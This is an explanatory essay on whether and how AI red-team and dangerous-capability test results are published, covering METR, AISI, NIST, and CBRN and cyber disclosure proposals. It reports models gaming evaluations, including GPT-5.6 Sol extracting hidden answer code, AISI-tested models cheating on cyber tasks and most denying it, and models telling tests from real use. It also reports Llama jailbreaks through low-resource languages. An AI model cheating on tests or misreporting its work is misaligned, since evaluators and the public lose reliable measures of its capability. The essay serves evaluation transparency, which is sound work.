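The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, citing WIRED, reports that Meta sent more than 45,000 prompts to other companies' chatbots in one round of testing in August 2025. Many were written as if by children in crisis. Parents could have used a comparison like that, but the documents WIRED saw do not show what Meta did with the answers. Meta called the work responsible, industry-standard safety testing. Character.AI said the testing broke its terms of service. If so, Meta would have had a legal reason not to publish the results, whatever they showed.

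## What is lost when red-team results are not released?

When a company or agency withholds red-team results, outside readers cannot interpret the published figures, and other testers cannot learn from the flaws it found. A developer can publish its good results and withhold the bad ones. The public cannot judge a decision to release a model, and people defending against its misuse have less time to prepare. The evidence is strongest that withholding makes published figures hard to interpret, and weakest that it reduces preparation time.

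### Figures without a method

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that many red-teaming exercises take place in private and are summarized in model reports too briefly for anyone to repeat them. It adds that the reports rarely include what a determined person could have done with a search engine. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a harmful answer gave anyone new help.

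Readers usually don't know what the red-teamers were told to look for either. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much these instructions matter. It first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human red-teamers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to hundreds of words of rules and definitions. Some publications printed them in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

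Feffer and colleagues took instructions that five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and AISI, had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each organisation's instructions in nine ways, targeting physical harm, psychological harm or loss of autonomy at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the general category, while the narrowest asked for step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. About 20,800 produced a usable response, and another AI model judged whether the response gave real help with the harm.

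Feffer and colleagues report the results as odds, the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. Attacks succeeded about 17% of the time overall, so changing the harm would raise the success rate to about 20%, and changing the model would raise it to about 21%.

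Other features of the instructions were also linked to the success rate. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. On GLM-5.2, the largest model in the experiment, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, while attacks with the most specific instructions succeeded 5.3% of the time. A developer could truthfully report either figure, but the two would give readers very different impressions of the model.

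The comparison between instructions and models is rougher than it looks because it covers only three kinds of harm and five models, and some harms are predictably easier to elicit than others. The five organisations' instructions also differed in several ways, so something other than the worked examples may explain their higher success rate. All the attackers were AI models, and people may stray further from their instructions. The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different flaws a team would find. The main patterns still held when the researchers repeated the work with a proprietary model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

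Despite these limits, the study gives readers a good reason to want the instructions. If a report describes few psychological harms, the model may be safe, or the testers may have spent their time on something else. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot publish the exact wording should describe it, including the harms it names, its length, and whether it contains examples or definitions. They make a similar compromise themselves, printing the instruction templates but offering the full set of attacks and responses only to researchers and safety teams who ask.

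### Successes that should not count

Testers must also decide which successes to count, and that decision can change a result much more than the instructions did in this experiment. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting the runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

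A reader who saw only the first number would have thought the model could handle tasks twice as long as the corrected number indicates. Leaving out the correction would have made the model look more dangerous than it was, so withholding methods doesn't always make a developer's model look safer. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

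The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
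| Left out entirely | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because METR had no data for several of the longest tasks after it excluded the cheating. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and readers can see why because it published all of them.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested also cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A capability score therefore needs to be reported with the computing budget and an explanation of how the testers handled cheating, neither of which would help an attacker.

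### The unpublished report on 139 flaws

Red-teamers who find a flaw can help people who build or test other systems, but only if those people hear about it. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days red-teaming AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, names the organisers as the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The participants found 139 new ways past the safeguards of several systems, including Meta's Llama model and a Synthesia tool that generates video avatars. Llama, for example, would give information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

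The exercise also tested AI 600-1, NIST's own public guide to the risks of generative AI. Participants used it to organise their attacks and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful.

The organisers completed a report but did not publish it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that this was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that such studies were already very difficult to publish under President Biden. NIST declined to comment, and the political explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

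The report does not appear to have come out since. A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that it was never published, and welcomed WIRED's article as a substitute. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), whose writers include members of Humane Intelligence, described the aims and design of the exercise but none of the flaws. It still called the agency involved "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

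The report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues that NIST published in November 2025 covers a separate pilot, though it could easily be mistaken for the missing report. In that pilot, testers tried seven applications in scenarios such as planning meals and discussing television without giving away the plot. The public therefore knows only the number of flaws, 139, and a handful of examples, all from the press.

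The companies whose systems were attacked probably learned the most, because their representatives were at the event. But anyone can download Llama and build a product on it, and most of the businesses that do were not there. A company running a Llama chatbot for Gujarati speakers would have wanted to know that the safeguards were weak in that language. Meta could improve the next version but could not repair the copies other companies were already using.

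The case for withholding was stronger for some findings than for others. A working method for getting terrorist recruitment information out of Llama could have helped someone misuse the model, but criticism of NIST's guide for vague risk categories would not have helped an attacker. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered changes to NIST's risk framework and called for more red-teaming of this kind. NIST's staff could presumably read the report while making those changes, but outside organisations that used the guide could not.

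Kennedy and colleagues also describe an exercise in Singapore, run with a government agency there, that covered nine countries and languages. They say it produced useful data for new tests that Singapore's government is now developing. Red-team results can evidently be useful long after the original flaws are fixed. But it is impossible to say how much others would have learned from the American report. The number 139 doesn't measure how serious the flaws were, and some may have been trivial.

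### How selective release misleads

Publishing some red-team results can leave readers worse informed than publishing none. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and a developer hires five teams that each have a 30% chance of finding it. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%

The developer will therefore probably learn of the flaw. But each team is more likely to miss it than to find it, so on average 3.5 of the five reports will be clean. If the developer publishes only the clean reports, readers have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one, and they will never see one that reports the flaw.

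How badly this misleads a reader depends on what the reader knows about the number of teams. Suppose two teams found the flaw and the developer publishes the other three reports. A reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has such a flaw, and believes that only three teams took part. Three misses in a row have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343 if the flaw exists and 1 if it doesn't, so the reader's estimate falls to:

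0.343 / (0.343 + 1) ≈ 0.26, or 26%

If a developer hires five red teams and publishes only three of their reports, the other two may describe a flaw that the developer knows about and readers don't. A reader who knew that the developer had hired five teams would at least ask what happened to the other two reports.

The 83% figure is probably too high for real teams, because teams with the same instructions and the same few days of access are likely to miss the same things. In the extreme case, where either all five teams find the flaw or all five miss it, the chance of finding it stays at 30%. A developer that hires several teams would learn more by giving them different instructions, and readers would need to know whether it had done so.

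The example shows what selective release could do, but it isn't evidence that any developer practises it. There is some evidence that two developers don't withhold every unfavourable finding. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's model report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found. But outsiders don't know how many other findings the companies received.

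Developers sometimes have the power to choose which findings are published. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore advised the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

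Some evaluators avoid the problem by paying for their own tests. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI hazards with 17 benchmarks. It funds these tests itself and keeps full editorial control, which it contrasts with its private evaluations for AI developers. The company has a commercial interest in advertising its independence, but it publishes the underlying results for others to examine.

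A result may be missing even though nobody suppressed it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page last updated in May 2026, had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR explains that it cannot test every model, that a full measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that it publishes any estimate it can stand behind once the model is public. Evaluators can prevent much of the suspicion by stating a publication rule like this in advance. A developer could do something similar by reporting how many red teams it hired and how many found a serious flaw (two of five, for example), which would give an attacker almost no information.

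### Judging the decision to release a model

Release decisions are hard to judge without test results, and the United States is a good example. Its main government testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used to publish assessments of models' capabilities. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing models privately.

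In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports. It had still not resumed by November, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The article contrasts this with car safety, where the government crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

During this period the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence on a decision shaped by rivalries among the president's advisers. Unless the results are released, outsiders can't tell whether the government was right to block one company's models and approve another's. Secrecy can also hurt developers, since a company that did well on the tests has no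 official report to cite.

The executive order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The government finished its testing framework by early August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore doesn't know what standard a model had to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose which companies took part.

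Defenders could also use those 30 days. If testers find that an unreleased model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of system, hospitals and power companies, if warned, could install overdue updates or watch their networks more closely. A general warning would be less useful to attackers because they would not yet have the model. When the government does not publish the finding, only the organisations it chooses to warn gain any time. This loss is inferred from how the arrangement works. It is unknown how often it has happened or how much damage an earlier warning would have prevented.

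### What private sharing can repair

People who favour confidentiality can fairly reply that unpublished findings may still reach those able to act on them. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI says that sharing information with companies leads them to improve their products, but its announcement gave no examples. The vulnerabilities that AISI reported to OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence, because the companies acknowledged them.

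Secret red-teaming has also led to major reforms. In 1997 a team from the US National Security Agency used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise was classified, but according to *AI Integrity* (2026), its findings directly prompted the creation of what became US Cyber Command. The military, however, could order changes to its own networks. Transformer points out that no AI company or federal agency is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, so they may ignore a private warning from the center. Publication would give them a reason to respond.

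Another argument for confidentiality is that ordinary readers may misunderstand raw results. METR's time horizons, for example, are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or do anything a person can do in that time. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR publishes its data with answers to common misunderstandings. That seems better than withholding the data, since people will form an opinion of the model anyway. The risk of confusion is a reason to explain results carefully, and perhaps to leave individual transcripts out of the public version.

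Finding no flaw does not prove that a model is safe, so a clean result can mislead even careful readers. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In the five-team example, all five teams would miss the flaw 17% of the time. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance of a flaw, then read five clean reports with none held back, should still put the chance at about 14%. Publishing the number of teams and their instructions would help readers avoid treating a clean result as a guarantee.

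Private sharing therefore repairs some of the losses much better than others:

| Loss | What private sharing repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a result | Governments and vetted experts can check the instructions, the handling of cheating and the excluded runs | Everyone else has a number without its context |
| Learning from flaws | The affected developer can fix its own system, and other developers can check theirs if someone tells them | Small companies, users of downloaded models and independent researchers may hear nothing |
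| Seeing a fair selection | An outside body can compare the published results with the full set, if it receives the full set | Readers must trust that body, and it must be free to object publicly |
| Judging a release decision | Officials can make a better-informed decision | The public cannot judge the developer or the officials |
| Time to prepare | The organisations that receive a warning can start work | Everyone else waits until the model is released |

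## What should be published about CBRN testing?

Three detailed proposals cover what an evaluator should publish about a test for dangerous biological capabilities. They differ mainly on who has to justify the decision. The industry's Frontier Model Forum would have developers publish a detail only if they are confident it is safe. Canada's ISED would have them publish it unless they have a good reason not to. Under STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three 2025 model reports, a developer either publishes the detail or has an outside party vouch for it.

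The Forum's proposal covers only biology, STREAM adds chemistry, and ISED's guidance applies to AI evaluation in general. None of them deals with nuclear or radiological testing in any depth, and developers publish much less about those fields.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the contents of a biological evaluation by how widely a developer should share them.

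| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | The research question, field of biology, type of test, participants' expertise, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation techniques |
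| 3. Private | The developer and, where they need it, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private question sets |

Tier 1 covers a fair amount, including the scores of human participants, the level of risk with and without safeguards, and one example question with any hazardous details removed. Reed and colleagues found no example question in the reports of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although all three belong to the Forum.

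Eight of the 18 categories can move to another tier depending on the result. If a model crosses a capability threshold, for example, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. A weakness would normally stay private, but the developer could share it more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

This flexibility makes sense for a working attack, but it lets the developer choose what to publish after seeing the result, which it may have commercial reasons to hide. Readers may also guess that something went badly from an omission, for example if a company usually names the field of biology and one report leaves it out. A developer could avoid both problems by deciding in advance which results would move an item to a more private tier, and giving that list to an outside party.

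### STREAM and its attestations

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote their 28 criteria with advice from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** who might misuse the model, how, and which of its abilities would help; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer.
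- **Test construction:** the number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how the graders worked and how often they agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the version tested, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.
- **Model performance:** the scores, their uncertainty, and the results under other test conditions.
- **Baseline performance:** how people did on the same test, who they were, and what time and resources they had, or why there is no such comparison.
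- **Interpretation:** the developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for the detailed version. Everything has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. The points measure only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a complete description of a useless test.

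STREAM includes an invented example of how to report what a score means. The developer says beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of science students, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. Readers then know that a score of 55% is reassuring and that 75% calls for more testing.

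STREAM allows for sensitive details in two ways, one of which is to let the developer redact part of a sample question. McCaslin and colleagues give an example that removes the organism and the laboratory steps but still shows the task, the approximate length of the missing passages, and the question's difficulty (harder than about half the questions on the test).

The developer can also omit a detail entirely and use an attestation instead. It gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, confirms in the model report that it has done so, and prints that party's statement. The developer then loses no points for the omission. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this for methods of defeating safeguards, and for elicitation work that the developer cannot describe safely.

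An attestation's value depends on its wording, which STREAM leaves open. Readers would learn almost nothing from "We received the prompts." A statement such as "We read the prompts, and we doubt that a stronger effort would have changed the conclusion" would be much more useful, especially if the signatory could have refused to sign. The public would learn more from even a weak statement than from the confidential US government reviews that CBS News described.

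### Canada's default

In its July 2026 guidance, ISED recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, it says they should publish the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The Forum's tiers do not include conflicts of interest, which matter because most published CBRN results come from the company that sells the model.

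ISED accepts withholding material in three cases: when a data set contains dangerous information, when a finding about attacks on the model would help someone misuse the model, and when publication would contaminate a test. Evaluators should still publish a substitute for whatever they withhold. To limit contamination, ISED proposes keeping a large share of the questions private, preferably held by an impartial outside body.

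ISED also wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's possible impact and risk, which seems to mean that a more dangerous model calls for a fuller report. The Forum's rule can have the opposite effect, because a more dangerous result gives the developer more reasons to withhold. Each position is reasonable for some details, since a dangerous result makes a working attack more sensitive and the quality of the test more important to the public.

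### Where the proposals conflict

**Elicitation.** ISED recommends publishing the prompts and settings that others need to repeat a test. STREAM adds the tools, the computing limits and the data used for any fine-tuning. The Forum recommends keeping most of this within trusted networks. Some of these details are more dangerous to publish than others. A recipe for training away a model's refusals could be very useful to an attacker, but a token budget would reveal only that more computing power may help, which is common knowledge.

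Publishing a model's test budget helps outsiders judge whether the budget was too small. In a case from autumn 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences, with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. It told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The outside assessment *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, since the tokens cost $50 and comparable scientists earn about $150 to $250 an hour. The estimate is rough, but it gives a specific reason to suspect that the model could have done better, and it would have been impossible if Anthropic had kept the budget private.

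**Uplift studies.** The Forum would publish who took part and whether the study was a controlled trial, but would keep detailed methods within trusted networks or fully private. McCaslin and colleagues do not score uplift studies, but after interviewing people who had run them, they recommend publishing as much about the task as is safe, along with how the evaluator recruited participants, trained them to use AI and prevented cheating.

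Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government institutes keep a secure register where researchers record their plans before collecting data. Approved reviewers could then check that a developer had not changed its measure of success after seeing the results. The public would still need a description of the study. Hong and colleagues published the design of their 153-person laboratory study, so the Forum's general preference for secrecy seems too strict, at least when the tasks are harmless stand-ins.

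**Threat models.** The Forum and STREAM conflict less here than they appear to. The Forum restricts "fully specified" threat models, and would keep those for the most severe threats mostly private. STREAM requires only the type of attacker, the general route to harm and the model's relevant ability. A developer can publish that much without listing the specific steps, which account for most of the hazard.

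**Interpretation.** The Forum puts detailed interpretation of results in Tier 2. STREAM requires the developer to explain publicly which tests led to its conclusion and what would have changed it. STREAM has the better case, because Stein-Perlman found unexplained verdicts in the 2025 reports.

### Does "it can't" need more evidence than "it can"?

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that details of the test are less hazardous if the model failed it, and that outsiders need those details to check the claim.

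One clear success can show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A developer that wrongly claims its model is safe may also release it with too little protection, whereas wrongly claiming that it is dangerous mainly inconveniences customers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, makes both kinds of claim. Anthropic judged that the underlying model had reached CB-1, its level for known weapons. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached CB-2, its level for new weapons.

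The outside reviewers agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but were uneasy about the evidence. The judgement depended heavily on a few experts' opinions, and Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May. It had let outside organisations assess the model for other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks. The reviewers wanted an outside body to see all the private evidence and publish its own conclusion, a demanding form of attestation.

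When a developer concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it should disclose more about its testing, but mostly about the effort involved: the budget, the number of attempts, the experts' qualifications and the result that would have changed the conclusion. A weapons question is equally hazardous to publish whether the model got it right or wrong, because people can read it either way. When a developer admits that a model has the ability, the public needs more information about the safeguards instead.

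### One invented test under three proposals

Suppose a developer writes 120 open-ended questions about why laboratory procedures fail. Of these, 100 concern baker's yeast and other harmless organisms, and 20 concern sensitive procedures. The developer's model scores 64% with its safeguards off, while 12 specialists average 58%. The developer also asks 60 beginners to grow a strain of yeast. Half use the model and web search, and half use web search alone. Red-teamers then find wording that gets past the finished model's safeguards.

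In the table, "restricted" means that vetted experts, governments or an attesting party may see the item. Where a proposal does not mention an item, the mark is based on the proposal's general approach, so some marks are judgement calls.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| General threat model: a beginner and a known agent | Public | Public | Public |
| Full threat model, step by step | Restricted, or private if very severe | Private (not required) | Restricted |
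| Number and format of questions | Public | Public | Public |
| One yeast question and its answer | Public | Public | Public |
| The other 99 harmless questions | Private | Private (not required) | Some public, most private |
| The 20 sensitive questions | Private | Private (not required) | Restricted |
| Token budget, attempts and tools | Partly public | Public | Public |
| Exact prompts | Restricted | Public, or restricted with an attestation | Public |
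| Scores of the model and the specialists | Public | Public | Public |
| Score that would have changed the conclusion | Restricted | Public | Public |
| Reasoning from the scores to the level of risk | Mostly restricted | Public | Public |
| Detailed design of the yeast study | Restricted or private | Public where safe (advice only) | Public |
| The words that get past the safeguards | Private until fixed | Restricted, with an attestation | Restricted |

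None of the proposals would have the developer publish the 20 sensitive questions or the working attack. All of them would have it publish the scores and one harmless example, although STREAM would also require it to say that the example, a yeast question, does not represent the sensitive part of the test.

They disagree mostly about how the developer got and interpreted its results. In this example, those details would not help anyone make a weapon, so the developer should publish them. If the prompts included a method for defeating safeguards, the developer should withhold that part and obtain an attestation.

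Suppose the model scores 95% and crosses the developer's threshold. Under the Forum's approach, the developer could withdraw the sample yeast question and much of the analysis, even though the question is as harmless as before. The developer would have better reason to be cautious about publishing a breakdown of which sensitive topics the model handles best, since an attacker could use it to decide what to ask.

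### Chemical testing

Developers often give a single verdict on chemical and biological risk, although most of the published evidence comes from biology. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports automated tests for biological risk but covers chemical risk only in evaluations run by people. The card also includes an organic chemistry benchmark, but Anthropic lists it among the model's useful scientific abilities.

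The outside reviewers found that only three experts had given feedback on how much Mythos 5.1 would help with chemical weapons. Even if all three had thought it gave little help, that would be weak evidence. If 63% of similar experts disagreed, there would still be about a 5% chance that three picked at random would all think it gave little help (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). With ten experts, the chance of unanimity would be about 5% if 26% disagreed.

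A developer should publish a separate conclusion for chemistry, along with the number of experts involved, their qualifications and how much they disagreed. This would not help an attacker, and it would prevent a large set of biology results from making the chemical assessment look more thorough than it was.

### Nuclear testing

US law keeps information about the design of nuclear weapons secret unless the government declassifies it. A private company would therefore struggle to write a good test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, because it does not have the secret answers and could not publish them if it did.

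In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. When Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the work that November, the agency said its expertise made it well suited to such testing. Anthropic disclosed no findings from the pilot because of the nature of the work, according to Firstpost.

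According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA then drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed NNSA to share it with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The company generated test conversations and ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic invented these prompts, which numbered more than 300, to protect its users' privacy.

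Anthropic published results showing that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. Readers can calculate from these figures that about 73% of the test conversations were worrying. With no false alarms, all the errors (3.8% of conversations) were worrying conversations that the classifier missed. These made up 5.2% of the worrying conversations, and 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73.

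Such conversations are rare in real use. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags up to about 3.7% of harmless conversations could plausibly have got all 80 right. At that rate, false alarms would vastly outnumber real cases among ordinary users. Anthropic did report that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, and that reviewing several flagged conversations together then identified them as harmless.

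The published figures describe the classifier, so they do not show whether Claude could give anyone meaningful help with a nuclear weapon if the classifier were removed. In October 2025, Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, drawing on interviews by WIRED, reported that Anthropic and NNSA were vague about this. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists welcomed the cooperation but said that secrecy requires a lot of trust in the people who decide what the classifier should catch. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to such sensitive information.

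An attestation would suit nuclear testing particularly well, because NNSA has the knowledge to judge the answers and the authority to decide what is secret. NNSA could state which model it tested, when, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the model gave meaningful help beyond public sources. It should not publish marks for individual answers, because confirming that an answer is right could reveal a secret. Even the overall conclusion might need clearance, but the date and the version tested should rarely be sensitive.

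The arrangement also depends on good relations between a company and the government. In March 2026, after a dispute over military use of Claude, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. If such a review ended the testing, the public would need to know, because earlier assurances would not cover newer models.

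### Radiological testing

A radiological weapon, such as a dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Very little has been published about testing for this risk. NNSA described its work with Anthropic as relevant to both nuclear and radiological risks, and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) mentioned dirty bombs when it covered the nuclear classifier. Anthropic's published results for the classifier include no separate figure for radiological conversations.

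The label "CBRN" can hide this gap. The CBRN section of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists only biology tests. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for all four kinds of risk, but by September the company's section headings covered only chemical and biological risks. Anthropic may have run other tests without reporting them.

Secrecy about nuclear weapon design is a weaker excuse for withholding information about radiological tests, because a dirty bomb does not use a nuclear reaction. A developer could at least state whether it tested for radiological risk, who ran the tests and what they concluded. If it ran no such test, it should not use "CBRN" to describe its results.

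### What a lay reader needs

Most people won't read 28 criteria. They need to know whether the model helps more than a web search does, whom it helps, and what remains difficult with its help.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare AI with a web search by dividing the success rate of people with AI by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. Readers also need the original rates, as they do for OpenAI's 65% fall in unsatisfactory answers. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small study a single lucky success would trigger it.

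Developers should also describe the comparison group. McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines increasingly include AI answers, so people with "web search only" may still be getting help from AI. Developers should describe the participants' training as well, to show whom the model helped. Some companies recruit their own employees, who may have more technical skill than the attackers they represent. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 studies of human performance and argues that such comparisons are generally not rigorous or well documented enough.

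In the invented yeast study, suppose 12 of the 30 beginners with the model succeeded, compared with 9 of the 30 without it. The developer could publish this summary:

> Among beginners without laboratory training, 40% of those using the model and web search succeeded, compared with 30% of those using web search alone. The difference could be due to chance, because the model's true effect on the success rate could plausibly be anything from a 14-point fall to a 34-point rise. Most of those who failed had contaminated their samples with other microbes.

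This summary is short enough for a news story, and it doesn't present a small study as proof of safety. If the developer had decided beforehand that a 20-point rise would be worrying, the summary should also say that the study could not rule out a rise that large.

The last sentence of the summary would need more careful wording if the study were closer to a real weapon. Naming the exact step where participants failed could show an attacker which step to get help with. The public version could say that most participants failed at hands-on laboratory work, and vetted experts could receive the details.

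## What should be published about cyber testing?

Reports on cyber testing mix three kinds of finding: how good the model is at attacking computers, flaws it found in other people's software, and weaknesses in its own safeguards. These need different publication rules because they differ in who, if anyone, can fix them. Software makers can usually fix a flaw, and the AI developer can repair its safeguards, though perhaps not completely. Nobody can patch a released model's hacking skill, so withholding its score doesn't allow time for a fix.

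### What a capability score needs

A cyber score, like any other, depends on the model's tools, computing budget and number of attempts. In its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI cites AISI's finding that raising the token budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI did not give the starting scores, so readers can't tell from this figure how far the models got.

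The budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a reader who saw only the small-budget results would also underestimate how fast models are improving.

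A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped at 10 million could truthfully report that its model never finished the range, even if the model would have finished it with a larger budget.

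AISI recommends publishing a curve of scores at different budgets, which shows whether the scores have levelled off or the final score is only a lower bound.

### Cost per success

A low success rate is less reassuring when trying again is cheap. If each attempt costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so:

expected cost per success = c / p

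If each attempt costs $100 and 5% of attempts succeed, a successful attack costs an average of $2,000 ($100 / 0.05). Saying that the model fails 95% of the time makes the same result sound much safer.

An attacker's actual cost to get one success could differ widely from the average. Twenty attempts, costing $2,000, have a 64% chance of producing at least one success, and an attacker who wanted a 95% chance would need 59 attempts, costing $5,900. The estimate is also less certain when testers make fewer attempts. If the 5% came from one success in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.9% to 24%, which corresponds to an average cost per success of about $420 to $11,000.

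A higher success rate can come with a higher cost per success. For example, if cutting the budget from $100 to $10 an attempt lowers the success rate from 5% to 1%, the model looks five times worse, but the average cost of a success falls from $2,000 to $1,000.

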